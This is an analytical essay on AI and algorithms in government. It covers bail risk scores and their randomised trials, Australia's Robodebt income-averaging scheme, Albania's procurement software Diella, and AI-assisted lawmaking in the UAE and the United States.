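Judges may override a risk score for two reasons, only one of which concerns prediction. A judge may think the score is wrong about the defendant. Researchers can test that belief by checking whether, for the same number of releases, the judge's decisions lead to less misconduct than decisions based on the score would. Or the judge may accept the prediction but think the threshold is wrong. A judge who considers youth a reason for mercy can agree that a nineteen-year-old is likely to reoffend and still keep him out of prison. This judge has made no factual mistake, but citizens may reasonably ask why the judge's view of mercy should prevail.

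Recommendations also influence judges independently of the predictions behind them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that the added recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

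The same protection can also cover harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. In both cases the judge shares responsibility with whoever attached the recommendation to the score. If nobody outside the courthouse knows who that was, citizens have lost some of their ability to hold anyone to account, even though a human judge signed the order.

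### The randomised trials

None of this shows whether defendants and the public would have been better off if judges had followed the scores. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, offers better evidence because judges received scores in randomly chosen cases. The court used the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted. The assessment adds up points for a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce separate ratings for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

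Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or demands cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble. The second kind of error is invisible, for the reason explained above, but random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway:

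1. Let *F* be the share of defendants whom the judge releases without bail and who then misbehave. The court can observe this.
2. Let *B* be the share from whom the judge demands bail, which the court can also observe.
3. Let *T* be the unknown share of all defendants who would misbehave if released without bail. Of these, *T* − *F* are among the people asked for bail.
4. The share wrongly asked for bail is therefore *B* − (*T* − *F*), and the total error rate is *B* + 2*F* − *T*.

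The two groups were formed at random, so *T* should be the same in both. It cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can measure the effect of the score without knowing how many errors either group contained.

The score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Without it, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases, and providing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Following every recommendation would probably have made decisions worse. For missed court dates and violent crime, relying on the score alone would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge.

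These results do not refute Kleinberg and colleagues. The Public Safety Assessment is a short list of points, while the New York model could find complicated patterns in much more information. The Dane County judge may also have been better at prediction than many judges in New York, and a trial of this size could miss a small improvement. The error rate also depends on a value judgement, because it counts a needless demand for bail as being as bad as a missed court date or a violent crime. Someone who thinks violence is far worse might object less to a harsh score. But the trial does show that a gain simulated with one model in one city is no evidence that a different tool would bring one elsewhere.

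Imai and colleagues examined 9,855 first arrests in a newer and larger trial in four Utah counties. Judges there decide from paper files, without a hearing, and most were much harsher than the recommendations. They demanded cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without scores and 46.1% of those with scores. The share of defendants released without bail was about 18% without scores and about 24% with them. The researchers caution that such raw comparisons cannot show whether the decisions were better, but they do show that judges still often rejected recommendations they had seen.

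### Who sets the threshold

In both trials, the score-based recommendation was release without bail in roughly two-thirds of cases. Judges working without the score released about 75% of defendants without bail in Dane County and about 18% in Utah. The comparison is rough because the defendants, laws and procedures differ, but a gap that wide suggests that local practice, more than the score, sets the threshold for release without bail. No ballot or statute in either place specifies a release rate like 75% or 18%.

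The best democratic argument for using an algorithm in bail decisions is that one with a published threshold could give citizens more control over bail than they have now. When each judge applies a private threshold, a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge is on duty, and voters cannot easily find out what the threshold is, let alone change it. Voters could see and change a published threshold.

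Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment already have something like a published threshold, a local formula that turns ratings into recommendations. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), courts, prosecutors, public defenders and other local stakeholders choose together which recommendation goes with which ratings, based on local values as well as statutes and resources. They are right to treat the threshold as a matter of policy. But they are courthouse professionals, not the public, so their choice is under democratic control only if elected representatives can see, question and overturn it.

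An instrumentalist might object that the public would choose badly. One notorious crime by a released defendant could frighten a legislature into lowering the threshold for detention and filling the jails. That danger is real, but a legislature could guard against it by delegating the threshold to a commission with a published goal, as Congress delegates interest rates to the Federal Reserve. Either body could use the model to see how many more people a lower threshold would jail for each missed court date it prevented.

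Defenders of the exchange could also argue that judges should lose the power to override the model, since the simulated gains seem to disappear when judges use their discretion. This would take power from judges without necessarily taking it from citizens, who could still change the threshold or abolish the system through their representatives. The Dane County results are a reason to demand a trial of the particular tool first, because binding judges to a poor one would lock in its errors. Defendants would also need a way to challenge the result. This is fairly easy with the Public Safety Assessment, which comes with a printout of its nine inputs and the events in the criminal record behind them, so a lawyer can spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else. With a model that adds together hundreds of flowcharts, a lawyer can still correct the record but will struggle to argue that the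 model weighs it unfairly. The largest measured gain comes from the kind of model that is hardest to contest, and a legislature might reasonably accept a smaller gain from a simpler one.

There is a good case for using prediction in bail decisions, although courts have yet to achieve most of the gains projected in the New York simulation. This does not justify giving up democratic control, because the improvement comes from ranking defendants more accurately. The public could set the threshold wherever it chose without losing any of that improvement.

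## Australia's Robodebt: savings that depended on removing checks

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare benefits that it said it had overpaid. Many of the people it pursued owed nothing, and a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later investigated. The government wanted to lower spending, and it could reach its savings target only by dropping the checks that caught mistakes. A court that uses a bail model, by contrast, can keep all its safeguards and still gain from better predictions.

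### How averaging created false debts

People on Australian benefits report their income every fortnight, and what they receive depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Tax records usually cover a whole year. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment, describes how the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the two:

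1. It took a person's income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported while on benefit.
3. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person didn't supply enough information, it decided that he or she owed a debt.

The department could then take the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds or bank accounts.

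Suppose a woman spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, which she reports correctly, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (these rates are invented). With earnings of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the department bills her A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

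Averaging works for people who earn about the same every fortnight, which many people on benefits do not. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains that students' earnings are especially likely to vary because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", as he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

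The woman could clear herself by proving which fortnights she had worked. But some claims went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips that long. She might also have moved house and never seen the letter, and under the scheme's rules, failing to respond led to a debt. In the department's 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed.

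### The savings and the bill

In its May 2015 budget, the government forecast that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the measure that began Robodebt. Later budgets expanded the scheme, and InQueensland's *Gross betrayal* (2023) puts the planned savings at A$4.7 billion. The scheme actually saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss that Eureka Street's *Robodebt* puts at A$565.2 million.

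The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach, and took about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Even if everyone had paid and nobody had sued, the government would have balanced its budget with other people's money, which is not a gain in efficiency.

In 2020 the government agreed to cancel the debts it had based on averaging and to refund what people had paid. A year later the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in which the government paid a further A$112 million. The judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

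The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. Based on these, the claimants alleged that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled again in 2025, before any court had tried that allegation, and the Federal Court approved the new terms in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. If the government pays the full amount, its net loss will exceed A$1.1 billion. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death.

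### The checks that could have stopped it

Human review was the simplest safeguard. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the Royal Commission explains that, before Robodebt, staff seldom relied on averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average would be reliable. In 2014 the welfare department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. An officer who recalculated a debt would therefore nearly always have changed the amount, though this does not mean that 95% of the people owed nothing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed that the new process could not gather the information needed to investigate a case properly. She told her superiors in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017, without success.

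In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required fortnightly figures. The department concluded that the plan would need new legislation. Officials at Human Services then removed the references to averaging from their proposal, and the version that went to Cabinet promised no change in how the government assessed income. This kept averaging out of public debate. A bill would have forced ministers to explain it to parliament, where any member could have asked what would happen to people with irregular work.

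Investigators disagree about some of the people involved. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet, allowed his colleagues to be misled because he never asked why legislation was no longer needed. Morrison (2026) replies in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that a later corruption inquiry cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, that inquiry examined six people. It found that one senior official intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that another misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

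The Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in early 2017. Social Services did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice when they met. The Royal Commission concluded that the two departments had thwarted one of the best chances to end the scheme.

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, and it repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews never read a 2017 ruling that such debts could not be legally enforced. A claimant who won could have her own debt removed, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else. If it had treated even one of these rulings as applying to the method itself, it would have had to stop using averaging. The Royal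 Commission recommended that officials bring significant rulings to the attention of senior staff and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, more than two years after the tribunal's objections. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that year.

### How objections correct errors

These failures support a general argument that contestation, meaning people's power to challenge decisions and get them changed, helps make decisions good. Officials and programs work only from what is in the records. The people affected often know what is missing, such as the date a job ended, and have a strong reason to point it out. But their knowledge improves decisions only if somebody has to listen and correct the mistake. A government that takes away their power to object therefore also loses a way to make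 its decisions more accurate.

It may also lose its means of noticing the loss. Every false debt that someone paid looked like money saved. The department announced that about 80% of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. But a debt could follow simply because nobody had answered the letter. The 80% therefore did not show how many people owed money, and the scheme could appear more successful as the department got worse at reaching people.

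Robodebt illustrates the causal argument against trading away control, which is that citizens need control to secure the benefits they were promised. The forecast savings depended on income averaging, which could produce debts on that scale only while nobody with the power to stop it took the objections seriously. Once the courts did, the government paid refunds and compensation instead of making the savings it had forecast.

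The government's own staff, its lawyers and the tribunal had all identified the problem, but nobody could make the department act on it. Claimants still had the right to object, but the government left it to them to do so and treated silence as agreement. A right to reply does little to protect people who never get the letter or no longer have their payslips, so the government should have had to prove a debt before collecting it.

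### Was the rule at fault, or the automation?

A defender of algorithmic government can answer that Robodebt failed because its rule was crude and unlawful, not because a computer applied it. The history largely supports this. Mass averaging began in July 2015 in a programme that staff ran by hand, a year before the online system opened. In 2017 the government restored a manual step before any calculation that used averaging, but the unlawful debts continued. If averaging was a long-standing practice, as Morrison maintains, the fault began even earlier. A program that used the woman's actual pay for each fortnight would have cleared her at once, perhaps more reliably than an overworked officer.

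So Robodebt is evidence that automation lets a government apply a bad rule to a great many people at little expense, but poor evidence that automation makes decisions worse. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described the software as extremely rigid and unable to go beyond the actions its designers had defined. An officer reviewing a file could at least have questioned why a student appeared to have earned exactly the same amount every fortnight.

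The defender's answer also doesn't weaken the case for letting people contest government decisions, because that case applies whether or not a computer makes them. Nobody sets out to adopt a crude and unlawful rule, so a government that promises to automate only good rules still needs a way to find out which of its rules are bad, and someone who can make it drop them.

The defender might give this job to expert auditors, but they would depend partly on what officials were willing to show them. The Royal Commission did suggest a body to audit automated decisions, along with a clear path to review and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them. An auditor with the power to block Robodebt could have repeated the 2014 comparison and stopped the scheme within a week. But the department made that comparison itself and carried on, and officials misled the Ombudsman,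 the outside investigator they already had. Misleading hundreds of thousands of people about their own wages is much harder. An auditor can still protect people who never open the letter, so a sensible government would want both an auditor and checks by the people affected.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that appeals can fail even when people use them. In the years up to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing document. Software helped to choose which applications to check, and having a foreign nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. But officials examined the files, and parents could go to court. For years the parents lost, because the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach to repayment and changed its position only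 in October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament did much to expose the injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

The Australian tribunal applied the law correctly, but the department ignored its decisions. The Dutch government obeyed its courts, but they had accepted a cruel reading of the law, so an audit that checked only whether the software followed the rules would have found nothing wrong with the repayment demands. Dutch parents needed the power to change the rule, which they could get only through politics.

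However, democratic politics was slow to protect people in both countries. Australia's governing parties went into the 2016 election proposing measures that would expand Robodebt, and voters re-elected them then and in 2019. Ministers had presented the policy as a crackdown on welfare cheats, and most voters would never receive one of its letters. An instrumentalist could conclude that benefit claimants need enforceable rights and independent courts more than they need elections, and that a government without elections could in principle provide those rights and courts.

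Robodebt gives some reason to doubt this, though it does not rule it out. The Royal Commission began only after voters had replaced the government in 2022, and the documents it published led to the second settlement. Ministers who had defended the scheme for years had little reason to order an inquiry into their own conduct. Courts stopped the debts, but finding out who had known what took a change of government. Because that change came seven years after the first letters, it is only modest evidence for elections.

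## Albania's AI minister and the promise of procurement without corruption

Robodebt went on for years because nobody made the department listen to the officials who questioned it. Albania's government, by contrast, sees officials' judgement as the problem. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a piece of software called Diella as a minister and promised that it would rid public procurement of corruption. Procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work from private firms, has caused many of Albania's worst scandals, and the European Union expects the country to tackle corruption before it can join.

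The promised benefits include greater freedom as well as honest decisions and lower costs. A builder who depends on public contracts has to stay on good terms with whoever awards them. If software could end that dependence, people who value self-rule would have to weigh the builder's freedom against the freedom to govern themselves.

### What the government announced and what it has built

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. That September, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which would become "100% free of corruption". The government did not say who would supervise the software or how it would prevent manipulation.

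According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama also said that the government was keeping final decisions and that Diella would only process data and supply quick answers. A system that only does this takes far less power from officials than one that awards every contract. Parliament could have asked him which he meant, but opposition members banged their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

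In January 2026, Diella was still mainly helping people apply for public services online. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a New York Times report, credits this with replacing a system in which people bribed officials to get documents quickly. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't involve tenders, and using Diella to compare bids was still only a plan.

The plan has moved slowly. In March 2026 Rama said that the modernisation of procurement through AI had to be complete in 2027, as NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports. In May he said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had approved them, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. The next step was to build the system, and in November he said again that the government was ready to start.

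The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a more precise target when the state's central purchasing body signed an agreement with UNOPS, the United Nations agency for project services. She wanted AI in procurement by "autumn of next year", to automate the process, cut costs and make it more transparent. She very probably meant autumn 2027. The government's notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, is undated, but the agreement provides six months of technical help, which Rama described as under way in November 2026.

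Rama presented a wider reform that November. A specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, now runs tenders for ministries. Large agencies are gradually handing theirs over too, and local governments can choose to. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë* gives his account of what Diella would do within this model and the government's assurance that decision-making "will remain human".

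| Task | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Helping people obtain public documents | In use since 2025 |
| Assembling a file on each firm from more than 40 public registers | Planned |
| Overseeing technical specifications and budget ceilings | Planned |
| Overseeing the examination and scoring of bids | Planned |
| Awarding contracts | Announced in 2025; the government now says people will decide |

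Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, which would work alongside Diella on particular procurement processes. In response to fears of a closed system, he promised that losing bidders could check every page by hand. Albeu reports him saying that the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen". According to 24 Orë's *Rama*, he still hopes to achieve his original goal of a procurement process carried out entirely by AI, though he calls it complicated.

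The system does not exist yet, so no one can measure how much corruption it prevents. Rama said that across Albanian procurement, negotiated contracts without prior notice fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He also said that 23% of contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania made much of its progress through ordinary reforms, before any AI assessed a bid. A fair test of Diella would therefore compare it with Albanian procurement as it is now, not as it was in 2012. The figures also do not show how much corruption remains, since a tender can attract several bids and still have a winner chosen in advance.

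### The investigation into the agency behind Diella

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems, developed Diella. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had its director and deputy director placed under house arrest. Tirana Times reports that the prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders.

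Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that seizure orders cover more than €40 million in assets. In August 2026 the investigation was continuing. The two officials and two company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted any of them, and no court had tested the evidence.

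The promise of incorruptible procurement depends on the people who build and run Diella, and prosecutors suspect the heads of the agency responsible for it of rigging tenders. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anybody tampered with the software.

In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Belinda Balluku, who was deputy prime minister at the time, of manipulating procurement for the €190 million Llogara tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025). If either accusation is true, some of the worst corruption came from people senior enough to influence how an automated system works.

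### How automation could make people freer

Suppose a builder bids for a contract to repair a school roof, and an official can reject her references as inadequate. Even if he is honest, she has a reason to flatter him and to keep quiet about a mistake he made last year, because her next contract depends on his goodwill.

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automated decisions can free people from this kind of dependence. They start from the ideal of non-domination and hold that only an agent with a will can dominate anyone. Software has no will or intentions. It also applies the same rule to everyone, and the builder gains nothing by flattering it.

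The argument extends a familiar defence of the rule of law. Laws protect people from the whims of officials, but officials still have to apply them. Someone has to decide what "adequate references" means, and that discretion restores some of the power the law was supposed to remove. If software applies the rule, there is less room for discretion.

Philip Pettit, the leading defender of freedom as non-domination, thinks official discretion is acceptable under four conditions. People must be able to contest decisions and have abuses punished. They must have good reason, by local standards, to trust the officials. Citizens must have equal influence over the laws that constrain those officials, and the laws must rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of police searches based on "reasonable suspicion". Even if a country met all four conditions, courts would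 often defer to the officer's judgement, and the person searched would still have been at the officer's mercy. They add that the trust condition is especially hard to meet.

This second point matters a lot in Albania. Rama calls it "a country of cousins", where everyone knows somebody and fair dealing is difficult. The idea that discretion would be harmless if officials were trustworthy is little comfort to a firm without connections in the right office.

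The obvious objection is that software carries out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a rule written by the powerful is better than their case-by-case decisions, because people know in advance where they stand and no longer need to curry favour. They also argue that software need not carry out its makers' will if it meets conditions like those for good laws: elected representatives or their appointees introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and those decisions depend only on factors that everyone can accept. A bank's lending program, designed by bankers for the bank's own purposes, would meet none of these conditions.

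The first reply is weaker for procurement than for most law. A criminal code applies to millions of people for years, so legislators cannot easily aim it at one person. But officials write new specifications for each tender, and they often know which few firms are likely to bid. They can write a rule that is public, fixed in advance and the same for everyone, but that only one firm can meet. The case for automated procurement therefore rests mostly on the second reply, and on whether Albania can meet its conditions.

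Sparks and Jayaram themselves think government by software lacks a subtle influence that citizens have over how officials apply the law. People can blame or resent an official who treats them badly, and officials feel the force of this. People can complain about a program but cannot sensibly resent it, and if they blame its designer, the designer can more easily plead that nobody could have foreseen the result. Albania's opposition raised a similar problem when it asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this loss matters. For a losing bidder, it probably matters less than getting a fair decision, provided that somebody remains legally responsible for an unfair one.

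### Officials who can object, delay and refuse

The legal scholar Michael Livermore thinks that making officials more obedient is itself a danger. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that liberal democracy needs the friction created when officials object to instructions, demand reasons or delay decisions they think are wrong, and when judges block orders. This friction slows down even an elected government, which Livermore considers a benefit because it protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Better software would not remove his worry, because a program that carried out every instruction perfectly would offer no resistance.

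Livermore uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms support public administration but people still argue and push back within its institutions. This is a milder meaning than Danaher's, under which people have little part in decisions. In what Livermore calls an "algoarchy", people can no longer push back in this way, and a few of them control a much more powerful state. Keeping a human in the loop is not enough to prevent this, because workers who sit alone and click "approve" have only formal control. The Albanian government says that decisions will remain human, but officials will be a check on the software only if they can reject its ranking and explain why to a colleague, rather than having five minutes to confirm it.

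Even so, Livermore accepts that relying more on algorithms may be defensible in Albanian procurement, where corruption is a recognised problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task. But he adds that contracts can also bring new communities into politics, or help local officials form alliances that challenge the governing coalition. Software designed to stop favouritism might not distinguish these uses from giving a contract to a relative.

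A critic could answer that if a city wants to support firms from a poor district, it should write that preference into its published criteria, where voters can judge it. This answer is good when the city controls the criteria but weaker when a national government does, since that government has little reason to include a preference that would strengthen its opponents. Albania left centralised purchasing optional for local governments, which preserves some of the independence Livermore wants to protect.

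The two arguments are compatible because they concern different directions of power. Sparks and Jayaram worry about the official's power over the builder below him, while Livermore values the official's power to resist the minister above him. Often both powers come from the same discretion, so software that removes it removes both. An official who can reject the builder's references to help his cousin can also refuse to reject them when a minister wants the contract to go to a friend.

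Which loss matters more depends on where the corruption is. Automation protects people from petty abuses of power if junior officials take most of the bribes and their superiors are honest. But if ministers and agency heads are corrupt, it may remove officials who stood in their way. Rama's remark about cousins fits the first case, while the accusations against Balluku and the heads of AKSHI, if true, fit the second. Even in the second case, human officials may not stop abuses from above, as Robodebt showed, and an Albanian procurement officer who refused an improper order might lose his job.

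### Where the discretion goes

Taking discretion from the officials who compare bids leaves it with other people. Someone still decides what the state will buy, what firms must show to qualify, how to weigh price against quality, and how the program treats a missing document. Others maintain the registers that supply the facts about each firm. Anyone who can change any of these settings may have more power than the officials had, because one change can affect every tender.

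Suppose an agency needs equipment that should cost about €2 million, and three firms bid €2 million, €2.2 million and €3.9 million. The specification requires a security clearance that only the third firm holds. A program that applies the rules correctly will reject the two cheaper bids and give the contract to the most expensive firm, even though nobody has bribed the evaluator. A losing firm that checks the evaluation by hand will find that the program followed the rules.

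Prosecutors allege that the AKSHI scheme worked in a similar way. *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* (2026), from the Albanian Mechanism, a newsletter highly critical of the government, quotes from their file. In it, prosecutors allege that the group controlled tenders from drafting the requirements to announcing the winner, inflated the budgets, and sought equipment at several times its market price. According to the newsletter, the agency also classified some contracts as secret, which let it disqualify firms without a security clearance. If this is accurate, a program that only scored bids would have left most of the scheme intact and made its results look more legitimate.

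Defenders can reply that the government plans to use Diella for specifications and budgets too. A program could compare the €3.9 million with past prices, detect that only one firm meets the clearance requirement, and send the tender back before anyone bids. It could do this for thousands of tenders, which human auditors could not. Such checks would be more useful against the alleged scheme than automatic scoring, and they require no transfer of authority, because the program only has to flag problems.

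But someone has to choose which past prices count as comparable and who may overrule the alarm. Some contracts do need security clearances, so the program must allow for them, and anyone who can classify a contract can exploit that exception. The program would also move from carrying out rules towards choosing policy. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) treats Sparks and Jayaram's argument as a case for automating routine tasks, and that argument gives less support to software that helps decide what the state should ask for.

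Centralising procurement could make corruption more damaging, because someone who controlled a national system could favour a firm everywhere, while an official in one ministry could sell only that ministry's contracts. The Albanian Mechanism reports that AKSHI, which controls Diella, has answered directly to the prime minister's office since 2017. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses if the institutions deploying it lack integrity. She has a political interest in saying so, but any prime minister who could quietly alter the system's criteria would gain the discretion that officials had lost.

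A single system may also be easier to monitor than hundreds of offices. If it recorded every change to a tender's specifications or scoring weights, and who made it, investigators would have evidence that a private conversation between relatives doesn't leave. This would work only if people outside the government had access to the record and the agency running the system could not edit it.

Rama's promise that firms can check the process by hand is therefore important, but it is not enough if they can check only how the program scored their bids. They would also need to be able to challenge the requirements safely before bidding begins. If the kidnapping allegation is true, somebody considered formal complaints about AKSHI's tenders threatening enough to silence by force. As with Robodebt, objections achieve little unless someone has to act on them, so firms would need an independent body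 that could cancel a rigged tender.

With such a body in place, automated procurement could reduce officials' arbitrary power without reducing democratic control, because parliament could still question the criteria and a new government could change them. Jukni reports in *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the European Commission has asked Albania to align its law fully with the EU's AI Act and create the institutions to apply it. Those institutions could provide some of this oversight if they did not answer to the office that controls Diella. Without outside oversight, a losing bidder would depend on the goodwill of whoever can change the program rather than that of a ministry official.

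## Laws and regulations drafted by machine in the United Arab Emirates and the United States

Albania's government wants software to help apply procurement rules, while the United Arab Emirates and the United States have started to use AI to help write laws and regulations. A builder who loses a tender can argue that an official broke the rules, but anyone who objects to a rule has to challenge the reasons for it. If a machine did much of the writing, citizens may not be able to find out what those reasons were, or whether anyone in government held them.

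### The Emirates' plan for faster lawmaking

The Emirates are a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. In April 2025 their Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a system linking all federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would track the daily effects of laws and regularly suggest changes. It would also shorten research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, speeding up lawmaking by up to 70%.

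The 70% figure is still a target. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said in November 2026 that the government was still developing the system and hoped to release it the following year. Specialists would review its drafts. Neither announcement gives the time a law takes now, so nobody outside the government could check the gain.

A cut of that size probably can't come from faster drafting alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a law takes 100 days, with 50 for research and drafting and 50 for consultation, review and approval. Software that did the research and drafting instantly would save 50 days. To reach a 70% cut, another 20 days would have to come out of the time people spend considering the draft.

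The government's own white paper, written with the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight and presented at Davos in January 2026, has more cautious priorities. It describes AI as an assistant to legislators and promises that people will decide at every critical point, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* reports that one of the white paper's principles puts coherent and clear legislation ahead of "faster law".

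In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a much broader plan to move half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of actions on its own. He said the change would be for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In September the Cabinet adopted an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. It analyses policies and legislation, gives ministers a final recommendation on each subject and monitors what happens afterwards, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

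On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole project. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include halving the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies. Mira, a software agent through which people will request government services, is due in March 2027.

It is hard to tell how much the promise of human decisions will mean in practice. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that the government would assess ministers on how well and how quickly they adopted the new tools. A minister who delays a machine's draft by a month for further review might look slow by that standard. This is a reason to expect ministers to defer to the software, though not evidence that they do.

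### American tools for repealing and drafting rules

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and leaves much of the detail to agencies, whose regulations also have the force of law. The Trump administration has tried to use AI to remove and write regulations.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up in 2025, developed an AI tool to go through roughly 200,000 federal regulations and find those the law no longer required. In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, DOGE expected the tool to mark about half of the regulations for removal, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. DOGE wanted those regulations gone by January 2026. It also said in the presentation that the tool had written all the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations*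 notes that the White House had not formally endorsed the full plan.

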